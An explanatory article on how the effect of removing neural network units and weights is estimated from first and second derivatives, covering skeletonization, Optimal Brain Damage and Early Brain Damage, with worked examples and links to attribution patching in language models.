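# Estimating the Relevance of Units and Weights by Approximating the Effect of Their Removal

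## The cost of removing a part, and why it was estimated

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing elements, called units, connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers, but it doesn't show which units and weights those answers depend on. One way to find out is to remove a part and see how much worse the network does. From 1988 on, researchers looked for formulas that would predict this effect without removing the part, mostly from the first and second derivatives of the network's error. They did this partly to make networks smaller and partly to understand them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs, now apply much the same formulas to language models.

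### A network of the late 1980s

Most of the early work concerns feedforward networks, in which units sit in layers and signals travel one way, from input to output. The standard description comes from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The input layer holds a pattern, such as the grey levels of an image. Each unit j in a later layer takes the activations yᵢ of the units below it, multiplies each by the weight wⱼᵢ on the connection from i to j, and adds up the results:

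xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ

It then passes the total through a squashing function, which turns a number of any size into one between 0 and 1:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

A total of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, and large positive or negative totals give activations close to 1 or 0. The curve is almost flat at both ends, where a unit is called saturated because further changes in its input barely change its output. Each unit also has a bias, which is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The units between input and output are hidden units, and the training data do not specify what they should compute.

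The training error E measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the actual activation of an output unit, d is the desired activation, and the sum runs over all output units and training patterns. Training lowers E by gradient descent, which moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This requires the derivative ∂E/∂w for every weight. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass, so there is no need to estimate them by changing the weights slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network.

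The pass starts at the output units, where the derivative for one pattern is just ∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ. Multiplying by the slope of the squashing function gives the derivative with respect to the unit's total input:

∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

The total is a plain weighted sum, so two more products finish the layer:

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ · yᵢ

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ · wⱼᵢ

Training uses the first. The second is the derivative for a unit one layer down, where the same calculation begins again. So one forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the error with respect to every weight and every activation, however many there are. Nearly all the estimates of importance rely on this.

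### The removal effect

Suppose training has finished and someone asks whether a particular hidden unit matters. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, gave the obvious definition. The relevance of unit i is

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

They called this difference the "relevance" of a unit. The same subtraction works for a weight or an input, and for output scores other than the error, so "removal effect" is a more general name. Removing a unit stops all its activity from reaching the rest of the network, which they pictured as switching a gate on its output from 1 (open) to 0 (closed). Removing a weight means setting it to zero.

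When the measure is the error E, a positive removal effect means that removing the part increases the error, so the part was helping. Zero means that the network does equally well without the part, and a negative value means that the network does better without it. For a score that should be high, such as the probability of the right answer, the meanings of positive and negative are swapped.

This definition is exact, and anyone with a trained network can apply it, but doing so is slow. Each unit requires a complete pass through the training set, so n units and p training patterns require on the order of n × p presentations. Mozer and Smolensky added that the definition is also awkward to apply when the training set isn't fixed or the experimenter doesn't know it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, considered the same experiment for single weights and called it "prohibitively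 laborious".

*Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) estimates the computing time needed to test the removal of each weight. One forward pass through a network with W weights takes time proportional to W, so testing every weight on M patterns takes time proportional to MW². A careful experimenter would delete only the weight whose removal does the least harm, then test all the others again, because the deletion may have changed their effects. That could take time proportional to MW³.

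*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained to read zip code digits from the US mail. It had 3,840 hidden units and 98,442 connections, but only 2,578 independent parameters because many connections shared weights. Training took 30 passes through 9,840 digits, or 295,200 presentations, and lasted about three days on a workstation. Removing each hidden unit in turn and testing the network on the whole training set would have taken about 38 million presentations, 128 times as many as training. Doing the same for each parameter would have taken about 25 million. These tests need no backward pass, but even if each presentation took a third as long as in training, testing every parameter would have taken nearly three months.

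Direct measurement was trivial on toy problems. Testing a network on ten training patterns with each of its four inputs removed in turn takes only forty presentations, and Mozer and Smolensky computed the true removal effects for a network of that size. This gave them something to check their estimate against, but it also means that the early checks mostly come from networks where nobody needed an estimate.

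Computers have become much faster since then, but networks and training sets have also grown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, describes a version with 61 layers. Each layer contains 385 blocks called experts, and each expert has 3,072 hidden units, so the experts alone contain about 72 million units. The training text ran to 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Testing every one of these units on every token would take n × p, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, token presentations. Only seven experts per layer, with about 1.3 million units in total, work on any one token, so an experimenter could skip much of this work, but the remainder would still be far too much to carry out.

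The usual experiment today is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a contrasting input, reruns the rest of the network, and measures the change in output. Studying one behaviour of a language model this way doesn't require the whole training set, but it still takes O(nk) forward passes for n data points and k components, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed activation patching on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. Patching all 14,336 neurons of one layer took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, while an estimate from gradients took about 0.3 seconds. For a thousand prompts, patching the layer would take between 15 and 35 hours, and the estimate about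 five minutes.

### Why large weights are a poor guide

Guessing a unit's importance from its weights takes the least computation, because it doesn't require running the network. A unit with large outgoing weights should have a large influence on the layers above it, but Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons why it may not.

The effects of a unit's connections can cancel. If a unit strongly drives two others that respond alike but push the output in opposite directions, it has little influence on the output. The receiving units may also be saturated. Suppose a unit contributes 3 to a receiving unit whose total input is 8. Without that contribution, the total falls to 5, but the receiver's activation falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933. If the total had been 3, losing the same contribution through the same weight would have lowered the activation from 0.95 to 0.5.

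Connections further on can also be weak, so a unit can strongly affect the units it feeds into but have little effect on the output. A unit's activity may also be nearly constant. It then sends nearly the same signal whatever the input, and a change in the biases of the receiving units could replace it.

Weight size can be a poor estimate of the effect of removal, as their smallest experiment shows. They trained a network on four inputs that correlated with the correct output to different degrees. The first correlated perfectly, so the network needed no other. The average weight from the first input was 3.15 and that from the third was 0.83, about a quarter as large. But removing the first input had a measured effect of 5.36, roughly ninety times the 0.06 for the third. The weights reflected the correlations in the training data, including those the network did not need.

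Le Cun, Denker and Solla granted that small weights matter least, other things being equal, and that deleting the smallest weights after training was a reasonable way to start. But they objected to equating magnitude with importance. The error can respond very differently to changes in two weights of equal size, and their size doesn't measure that difference.

### Predicting the change from slope and curvature

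Derivatives do contain it. The standard tool is the Taylor series, which predicts a function's value at a nearby point from its derivatives at the present one. Number the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and change each weight wₖ by a small amount δwₖ. Le Cun and colleagues wrote the resulting change in error as

δE = Σₖ gₖ δwₖ + ½ Σₖ hₖₖ δwₖ² + ½ Σₖ≠ₗ hₖₗ δwₖ δwₗ + higher-order terms

The slopes gₖ = ∂E/∂wₖ form the gradient, which backpropagation computes. The second derivatives hₖₗ = ∂²E/∂wₖ∂wₗ form a square table called the Hessian. Each diagonal entry hₖₖ is the curvature along one weight, or how fast the slope changes as that weight changes. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much a change in one weight alters the slope along another.

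Deleting weight k is a particular change, δwₖ = −wₖ, with all other weights left alone. Most of the sums then vanish:

δE ≈ −gₖwₖ + ½ hₖₖwₖ²

The first term alone is a first-order estimate of the removal effect. Both together are a second-order estimate.

A network with a single weight shows what each term does. Suppose the error is E = (w − 2)² and training stops early, at w = 3, where the slope and curvature are both 2. The first-order estimate of the change in error from deleting the weight is −2 × 3 = −6. The curvature term adds ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, so the second-order estimate is +3, which matches the true change of 4 − 1 = 3. The first-order estimate has the wrong sign because the error falls as w shrinks from 3 to 2, then rises as w shrinks to 0. If training runs to the end, at w = 2, the slope and the first-order estimate are both zero, although deleting the weight raises the error by 4.

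The second-order estimate is exact here only because the error is quadratic, which real error functions are not. A Taylor series is most reliable near the point where the derivatives are taken, and setting a large weight or a highly active unit's output to zero may move far from that point.

The terms also differ in how much computation they require. The gradient has one entry per weight, while the Hessian has the square of that number. For the network of about 2,600 parameters that Le Cun and colleagues worked with, that was 6.5 million entries, and they called the matrix enormous and very difficult to compute. Much of the disagreement between the methods is about which parts of the Hessian can be ignored.

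The same expansion also works for a change in an activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies it to language models. The gradient term is attribution patching, which estimates the effect of activation patching with less computation, and the Hessian term is the leading part of that estimate's error.

### Shrinking networks and understanding them

Researchers wanted these estimates for two purposes, which the early papers often don't separate. The first was to make networks smaller. With a fixed amount of training data, a network with too many weights tends to do poorly on new cases, while one with too few cannot represent the data. Smaller networks also run faster. Mozer and Smolensky also suggested starting with a large network and trimming it later, because a network with many hidden units learns quickly.

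The other purpose was to understand the network. Mozer and Smolensky wanted to describe a network's behaviour with a few rules instead of a great many parameters. To do that, they were willing to take a simple network that got 95% of cases right over a complicated one that got all of them right. Le Cun and colleagues mainly wanted smaller networks, but they also used their measure interactively to help redesign a network by hand.

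Other researchers shrank networks without measuring the importance of their parts, by adding a penalty to the training error that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Reed and Marks treat this as the other main family of pruning methods. Mozer and Smolensky decided against it, partly because they found it tricky to balance the penalty against the error. They also wanted an explicit number for each unit, to direct attention to the most important ones.

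An estimate can be good enough for pruning a network and still mislead someone trying to understand it. Pruning mostly requires knowing which parts matter least, and retraining after each cut repairs moderate mistakes. To understand a network, people need to know which parts matter most, and often how much they matter. Retraining can't fix mistakes in that case, because it produces a different network from the one they are trying to understand.

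The main estimates differ in what they remove, what they differentiate, and what they allow to change afterwards.

| Quantity | What is removed | What is differentiated | What may adjust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated relevance (skeletonization) | A hidden or input unit | The error, once, with respect to a gate on the unit | The remaining weights, through retraining |
| Saliency from the Hessian's diagonal | A weight | The error, twice, with respect to that weight | Nothing within the estimate; the remaining weights through later retraining |
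| Saliency from the full Hessian | A weight | The error, twice, with respect to every pair of weights | All other weights, by a calculated amount in the same step |
| Contribution | Nothing; activation times weight describes a unit's input to one output unit on one pattern | Nothing | Nothing |
| Input sensitivity | Nothing; the derivative describes a small change in an input | An output or the error, once, with respect to the input | Nothing |
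| Attribution patching | An activation, in favour of its value on a contrasting input | An output score, once, with respect to the activation | No weights; later activations respond only as the gradient predicts |

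## First derivatives: relevance scores in skeletonization

Skeletonization, Mozer and Smolensky's method, uses one derivative per unit, computed on the intact network, to estimate the effect of removing that unit. It then deletes the unit with the lowest estimate, retrains the network and repeats the process. The estimates were often far too small, and under the usual squared error they could rank units in the wrong order. With a different error function, they were still good enough on small problems to find units the network did not need.

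### A gate on every unit

Removing a unit is all or nothing, but a derivative needs something that can change by a small amount. Mozer and Smolensky therefore let the gate on each input or hidden unit i take any value αᵢ between 0 and 1. A unit j in the next layer then computes

yⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ yᵢ)

where f is the squashing function. At αᵢ = 0.9, for example, unit i passes on nine tenths of its activation. In these terms, the relevance of the unit is

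ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

The derivative of the error with respect to the gate, at the intact network, is the limit of

[E(αᵢ = γ) − E(αᵢ = 1)] / (γ − 1)

as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 this fraction should be very close to the derivative. Mozer and Smolensky assumed that it would still be roughly equal to the derivative at γ = 0, with the gate fully closed. There the denominator is −1 and the fraction equals −ρᵢ, so the estimated relevance is

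ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, taken at αᵢ = 1

The minus sign gives useful units positive scores, because the error falls as a useful unit's gate opens.

Nobody has to move a gate, or even build one into the program. The gate only multiplies the unit's activation, so for each pattern

∂E/∂αᵢ = yᵢ · ∂E/∂yᵢ

and backpropagation already computes the last factor. One forward and one backward pass through the training set therefore score all the units at once.

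Mozer and Smolensky found that the derivative fluctuated strongly over time, and that an average over recent values gave better results. Each new score is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the latest measurement:

ρ̂ᵢ(t + 1) = 0.8 ρ̂ᵢ(t) − 0.2 ∂E(t)/∂αᵢ

The last three measurements make up about half of the score. The skeletonization paper has a plus sign before the last term, as does a later survey, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The plus sign must be a mistake, because it would give useful units negative scores.

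The whole procedure is a loop:

1. Train the network until every output is within a set margin of its target.
2. Compute the estimated relevance of each unit.
3. Remove the unit with the smallest estimate.
4. Return to step 1, and stop after a number of removals chosen in advance.

In any one experiment they trimmed either the inputs or the hidden units, though they saw no reason not to do both.

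Step 3 uses only the order of the scores, so it does not matter if they are all ten times too small. Their size would matter for deciding when to stop. Mozer and Smolensky suggested that a large jump in the smallest score might indicate that further trimming would do serious damage, but they did not test this. Reed and Marks describe the method as deleting a unit once its score falls below a threshold. That version depends on the size of the scores, and a threshold that suits one network may be wrong for another.

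### The area under the slope

To see what the estimate leaves out, imagine closing a gate gradually from 1 to 0 and adding up the changes in error along the way. The total has to equal the relevance:

ρᵢ = ∫₀¹ (−∂E/∂αᵢ) dαᵢ

On a graph of −∂E/∂αᵢ against the gate setting, the true relevance is the area under the curve between 0 and 1. The estimate is the height of the curve at 1, where the gate is fully open. If the curve is flat, the height and the area are equal because the base has length 1. If the curve rises as the gate closes, the estimate is too small. If the curve crosses zero, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Some later methods average the derivative at several gate settings between 0 and 1.

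Mozer and Smolensky assumed that the approximation held all the way down to a closed gate. They did not prove that the curve would be close to flat, but supported the assumption with experiments in which networks trimmed by these scores did well.

### Squared error and well-trained outputs

A single output unit is enough to show how badly the assumption can fail. Give the unit a gate of its own, a target of 1 and an activity of a. Under squared error (without the factor ½, which Mozer and Smolensky left out), the error at gate α is (1 − αa)². Closing the gate raises the error from (1 − a)² to 1, so the true relevance is

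1 − (1 − a)² = 2a − a²

The slope is −∂E/∂α = 2a(1 − αa). With the gate open, this gives an estimate of

2a(1 − a)

For a = 0.9, the true relevance is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.18. The curve here is a straight line that falls from 1.8 at gate 0 to 0.18 at gate 1. Its average height equals the true relevance, but the estimate uses only its height at gate 1.

More training makes the estimate worse. As the activity approaches the target, the true relevance rises towards 1, while the estimate falls towards 0.

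| Activity a | True relevance, squared error | Estimate, squared error | True relevance, linear error | Estimate, linear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The same thing happens to hidden units, for a reason that has nothing to do with the details of this example. Turning down a unit's gate by 1% has the same effect as shrinking all its outgoing weights by 1%. The gate derivative over the whole training set is therefore a sum over those weights:

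∂E/∂αᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ

Once gradient descent reaches a minimum, every ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ is zero, so every hidden and input unit gets an estimated relevance of exactly zero, however much the network depends on it. Mozer and Smolensky stopped training once the outputs were within a margin of their targets, so their derivatives were small but not zero.

Their remedy was to use two error functions. They went on training the weights with the squared error, but they computed relevance from the linear error

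E = Σ |d − y|

where d and y are again the desired and actual outputs. For the single output unit this is 1 − αa. Its slope is the same at every gate setting, so the true relevance and the estimate are both a. The remedy requires a second backward pass, because that pass now starts from +1 or −1 at each output, depending on whether the output is too high or too low, and no longer from the size of the remaining error. A nearly correct output therefore counts as much as a poor one. And since training minimises the squared error, the derivatives of the linear error don't have to vanish when training ends.

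The linear error makes only the last step linear, from output to error. A hidden unit also acts through the squashing function of the units above it, which is still curved. Suppose a hidden unit contributes 3 to an output unit with no other input, so that the output is 0.95 with the hidden unit and 0.5 without it. If the target is 1, removing the hidden unit raises the linear error by 0.45. The slope of the squashing function at the intact network is about 0.95 × 0.05, and multiplying it by 3 gives an estimate of only 0.14. Under squared error, the true effect is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.013. The linear error therefore helps a great deal, raising the estimate from 5% to about 30% of the true effect. But the estimate gets worse as the output saturates. If the hidden unit contributes 5, removing it raises the linear error by 0.49, while the estimate is 0.03.

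The linear error also works best when the targets are at the ends of the output range, because an output can then approach its target from only one side. This was the case in Mozer and Smolensky's experiments, where activities ran from −1 to 1 and every target was −1 or 1. Suppose instead that the target is 0.5 and the output unit overshoots slightly, to 0.51. Removing the unit raises the error from 0.01 to 0.5, so its relevance is 0.49. But closing the gate a little *reduces* the error, so the estimate is −0.51, as if the unit did harm. With an output of 0.49, the estimate would have been exactly right. Second derivatives also deal with a vanishing slope, and they don't have this problem with targets in the middle of the range.

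### Finding the units that matter

Mozer and Smolensky compared estimates with measured removal effects in what they called the cue salience problem, the network with four inputs whose weights turned out to be such a poor guide. It had one hidden unit and one output, and they trained it on ten patterns, 100 times from different random weights. These are the averages:

| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D |
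|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Measured removal effect | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The estimate is highest for input A, the only one the network needs, and close to zero for the other three. Mozer and Smolensky considered the estimated and measured profiles qualitatively identical. That is fair for the gap between A and the rest, but not for much else. The estimate for A is less than a tenth of the measured effect, probably because a trained network's units are close to saturation. Among the other inputs, B has the largest measured effect but the lowest estimate. Pruning by the estimates would therefore remove B first and keep the useless D for longer, though this would do little harm here, since removing B raises the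 error by only 0.07.

The choice of error function mattered more in another small task. The network had four binary inputs, A to D, and had to switch its output on when A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. It had two hidden units, and after training one responded to the rule (A and B on) and the other to the exception (all inputs off). Mozer and Smolensky judged the rule unit more relevant because it accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs and the exception unit for only one. Over 100 runs, the linear error gave the rule unit an average score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.005. The squared error reversed the order, giving the rule unit 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033.

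The reversal occurs because squared error shrinks the score of whatever the network has learned well, so trimming by it would have deleted the rule and kept the exception. The network always learned the exception last, so the exception's output error was still larger than the others when training stopped. In the example of the single output unit, a pattern with an output of 0.9 adds 0.18 to the estimate and one with an output of 0.99 adds only 0.02, so one poorly learned pattern can outweigh several well-learned ones.

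Mozer and Smolensky tested the full skeletonization procedure on the train problem, which they adapted from a study of how people and machines learn rules. The network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by seven features. Two features were enough if they were either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. Six of the seven features correlated partly with the direction, and the fully trained network used nearly all of them. Skeletonization then cut the inputs from seven to two, and in all 100 runs it left one of the two sufficient pairs. Seven features form 21 possible pairs, so random removal would succeed 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. Other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

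This is the best evidence in the paper that the scores contain useful information, because it compares them with chance and with other ways of choosing, but it tests only their order. To succeed, the method had to give a low score, five times in a row, to an input the network could do without, so the scores of the surviving inputs could have been wrong by any amount.

### Starting large and trimming down

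Mozer and Smolensky also used skeletonization to train small networks that were hard to train directly. One task was a multiplexor, in which two control inputs determine which of four data inputs the network must copy to its output. They trained one set of networks with four hidden units from the start. They started another set with eight and removed four from each network, one at a time, retraining after each removal. They counted a run as a failure if it didn't reach the required accuracy within 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

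Trimming a larger network was more reliable than starting with four hidden units: 17% of the networks that started with four failed, and none of the trimmed networks did. The median time to train the ordinary network was 52 epochs. The larger network took 25 epochs with all eight units, and 45 in total by the time it was down to four. The typical trimmed network probably still took more computation overall, because an epoch with eight hidden units requires about twice as much arithmetic as one with four.

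The other task was to learn twenty arbitrary pairs, each matching a random input pattern of 20 elements with a random output of two elements. Mozer and Smolensky made ten such training sets and ran each 100 times, comparing networks that had two hidden units throughout with networks trimmed from six to two. Overall, 17% of the ordinary networks and 8.3% of the trimmed ones failed. The trimmed networks did better on nine of the ten sets, and on one of those none of them failed, compared with 33% of the ordinary networks. On the fifth set they did worse, with 55% failing against 38%. That set accounts for about two thirds of all the failures among trimmed networks. Without it, the average failure rates would be about 15% for the ordinary networks and 3% for the trimmed ones.

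These two experiments are better evidence for starting with a large network than for the relevance scores. They compared the pruned networks with networks that were small from the beginning, so they don't show whether removing units at random would have worked as well. Random removal might have come close, since the networks often stayed within the required accuracy after losing a unit, even without retraining. The 2020 survey of pruning methods cites the multiplexor result as an early sign that a network may need more units to find a solution than to represent it.

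### Later checks on the scores

Segee and Carter asked whether pruning by relevance makes a network more fragile. A pruned network has fewer redundant units, so the failure of a weight, for example through a hardware fault, might increase its error more. As Segee (1992) describes in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, they trained two networks with 100 hidden units and the same initial weights to reproduce a sine function. From one of them, they removed the least relevant unit every 500 epochs until 30 were left. They then set each weight in each network to zero, one at a time, and recorded the rise in root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error).

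According to Reed and Marks, plots of the rise in error against the size of the deleted weight were essentially the same for both networks, and the pruned one was not significantly more sensitive to damage. Segee and Carter also found that a unit's relevance was a good predictor of how much the error would rise if the unit lost its largest weight. This links relevance to the measured effect of a deletion in a network much larger than Mozer and Smolensky's, although Segee and Carter deleted a single weight rather than the whole unit.

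The result on fragility is modest because the unpruned networks were already fragile. In the networks of 100 hidden units that Segee trained on the same function, losing the most critical weight raised the error by 1.4 to 2.8, depending on the training method. A network that always output zero would have had an error of only about 0.7. Segee concluded that most of the weights contributed little after training, so removing them had little effect.

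Segee also found that raising or lowering a weight by 10% increased the error by about the same amount, roughly a tenth of the increase from deleting the weight. The error therefore rose in roughly straight lines on both sides of the trained value, like a V. The slope at the bottom of a V doesn't show how steep the sides are, but multiplying the error increase from a 10% change by ten would have predicted the effect of deletion quite well.

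Three decades after skeletonization, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues made a much larger comparison with actual removal in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019). They credited Mozer with the gate and put one on each filter of several large image classifiers. A filter, the convolutional network's counterpart of a unit, applies the same small set of weights all over an image. The average gate derivative tends to zero as training converges, but the derivatives for individual batches of images don't vanish, so the researchers squared each of these before averaging. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling, but the score no longer distinguishes a helpful filter from a harmful one.

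They then set each filter to zero in turn, measured the change in error on a few thousand images, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the gate scores. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.965 for ResNet-101, 0.932 for DenseNet-201 and 0.999 for VGG11-BN, three standard image classifiers. Ranking the filters by the size of their weights gave 0.587, 0.300 and 0.812. These figures are for all layers together. Within single layers, the correlation for the gate scores averaged 0.87 for ResNet-101 and 0.85 for DenseNet-201, so part of the overall agreement came from ranking filters in important layers above those in unimportant ones.

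The agreement also depended on the gate's position. In a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, the rank correlation for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate just after batch normalisation and 0.275 with the gate just before it. Batch normalisation rescales a filter's output to a standard spread. If the gate comes first, closing it slightly may change almost nothing, because batch normalisation scales the signal back up. Closing it completely leaves no signal to scale. The curve of slopes would then be close to zero at its right-hand end and have nearly all its area near gate 0. This is about the worst case for an estimate that uses only the right-hand end.

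Molchanov and colleagues also found support for the retraining loop. When they removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101 in one step and then retrained it, the network misclassified 25.3% of test images. The error fell to 24.6% when they removed the filters in small groups and computed new scores each time.

Other researchers turned the gate into a trainable parameter. In Network Slimming and Sparse Structure Selection, two methods that *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* traces back to skeletonization, this parameter is a scaling factor on each channel of an image network. A penalty pushes these factors towards zero, and channels whose factors reach zero can be removed. Because training closes the gate, these methods don't have to extrapolate from an open gate to a closed one. But they again have to balance the penalty against the error, which Mozer and Smolensky had wanted to avoid.

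The original gate derivative is still in use. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) applies it to models that process both images and text, where it scores attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another. A head's score is the derivative of the next-token loss with respect to a gate on the head, evaluated at gate 1. The score has no minus sign, so a negative value marks a head that supports the correct answer. The paper justifies the score as the effect of a small change in the gate, which is a safer claim than predicting the effect of removing the head. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and it has the same weakness as squared error, because its slope shrinks as that probability approaches 1. On tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, all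 the heads will tend to score close to zero, including those the prediction depends on.

Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that they could also put gates on individual connections, and that Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for connections. The derivative for a connection's gate is the connection's weight times the slope of the error along that weight, which again is zero once training has converged. The version that Le Cun and his colleagues published drops this term and uses the curvature of the error.

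## Second derivatives: saliency in Optimal Brain Damage

Optimal Brain Damage scores individual weights by the curvature of the error instead of its slope. Le Cun and colleagues defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error from deleting it, which they estimated as half the error's curvature along that weight, times the weight squared. On a digit-reading network that was already state of the art, the estimates predicted the change in error well until about 30% of the weights had been deleted. They are less reliable for weights whose deletion has a large effect.

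### Half the curvature times the weight squared

Of the terms in the Taylor series, Le Cun and colleagues kept only each weight's own curvature. Each of their three assumptions removes one of the others:

- The *extremal* assumption is that training has converged to a minimum of the error. Every slope is then zero.
- The *diagonal* assumption is that the effects of deleting several weights simply add up, so the interactions (the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian) don't matter.
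- The *quadratic* assumption is that the error is close to a quadratic function of the weights, so the higher-order terms are negligible.

What remains is

δE ≈ ½ Σₖ hₖₖ δwₖ²

For the deletion of weight k alone, this gives the saliency

sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 200 therefore has the same saliency as a weight of 1 with a curvature of 2. Deleting the smallest weights first amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same in every direction, as Hassibi, Stork and colleagues pointed out in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) still lists weight magnitude, along with sensitivity to derivatives, among the most common pruning criteria.

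At a minimum of the error, no curvature can be negative, so no weight gets a negative saliency. OBD's saliency therefore can't mark a weight as harmful, even if setting that weight to zero would carry the network over a hump in the error to a lower value. Skeletonization's relevance score can, in principle, mark a unit as harmful.

### Before training has converged

Adding the curvature term corrects the first-order estimate that failed for the gated output unit. The unit's gate α acts as a weight of 1, which deletion sets to 0. The second derivative of the squared error (1 − αa)² with respect to α is 2a², so the curvature term is ½ × 2a² × 1² = a². Adding this to the slope term, 2a(1 − a), gives 2a − a², the unit's true relevance.

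| Activity a | Slope term | Curvature term | Sum | True relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.9801 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

At an activity of 0.9, the second-order estimate gives the exact value, 0.99. OBD leaves out the slope term and gives 0.81, which is too low, but unlike the first-order estimate it gets more accurate with further training.

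The curvature term also handles targets in the middle of the range. With a target of 0.5 and an output of 0.51, the linear error made the unit look harmful. Under squared error, removing the unit raises the error by 0.2499, and the curvature term alone estimates this increase as 0.2601.

People often stop training early on purpose, though, because a network that trains to the very end can fit the noise in its data. Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann, in *Early Brain Damage*, worked out what this does to the saliencies. For a weight w with slope g and curvature h, they defined three quantities:

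A = ½hw²  B = −gw  C = ½g²/h

A is OBD's saliency. A + B estimates the effect of deleting the weight now. A + B + C estimates the effect of deleting it once training has finished, where C is the drop in error that the remaining training would bring. This last sum is called Early Brain Damage (EBD).

In the earlier example of a single weight with the error (w − 2)², where training stopped at w = 3, A is 9, B is −6 and C is 1. OBD's estimate, A, is three times the true effect of deleting the weight now (3) and more than twice the effect of deleting it at the minimum (4). If training stops at w = 1 instead, A is 1, while the two true effects are still 3 and 4. The second case is probably more typical, since training usually starts from small weights and early stopping keeps them small.

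Errors that large ought to matter, but in practice they hardly did. Tresp and colleagues trained networks on three public data sets until the error on held-out validation data began to rise. They deleted half the weights by each score, retrained, and measured the mean squared error on test data, averaging over five ways of dividing the data:

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Boston housing |
|---|---|---|---|
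| Before pruning | 0.0340 | 0.1625 | 0.2283 |
| OBD (A) | 0.0328 | 0.1652 | 0.2275 |
| Slope term added (A + B) | 0.0331 | 0.1657 | 0.2178 |
| EBD (A + B + C) | 0.0326 | 0.1647 | 0.2160 |

EBD did best each time, but the only noticeable gap was on the housing data, at about 5%. On the other two sets, A + B did slightly worse than plain OBD, although it should better estimate the immediate effect of a deletion. Tresp and colleagues concluded that OBD's rankings were also reasonable. They did not compare against random deletion, so the results could also mean that retraining repaired most of the damage regardless of which weights were deleted.

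### Several weights at once

The diagonal assumption adds no error when a single weight is deleted and all others are held fixed, because only one δw differs from zero and every interaction term vanishes. It matters when several weights are deleted together.

Suppose the error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Each weight has a curvature of 2 and a saliency of 1, and deleting either one raises the error by 1. Deleting both raises it by 4, twice the sum of the saliencies. The sum can also be too high. If the error is (w₁ − w₂)² and both weights are again 1, each has a saliency of 1, but deleting both leaves the error at 0 because they only cancelled each other.

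The interactions between weights also determine how far the remaining weights could compensate for the removal of one, and Hassibi and colleagues built this compensation into their method.

### Large weights and saturated units

The error of a real network is not quadratic, mainly because of the squashing function. For example, suppose two output units are each fed by one hidden unit through one weight. The first receives a contribution of 3 and outputs 0.95, and the second receives 1 and outputs 0.73. Both outputs equal their targets, so training has converged and the slope of the error with respect to each weight is zero. Deleting either weight lowers its unit's output to 0.5.

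| Contribution through the weight | Output before deletion | True rise in squared error | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.205 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.053 | 0.039 |

The first weight matters about four times as much as the second, but it has less than half the saliency, so OBD would delete it first. The first weight's output unit is close to saturation. The curvature there describes small changes well, but deleting the weight moves the unit to the steep middle of the curve. For weights like this one, using second derivatives instead of first doesn't solve the problem that saturation caused for skeletonization.

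Reed and Marks objected to OBD, arguing that removing a weight completely is not necessarily a small change. They added that it is easy to plot error surfaces that look nothing like a quadratic over large distances.

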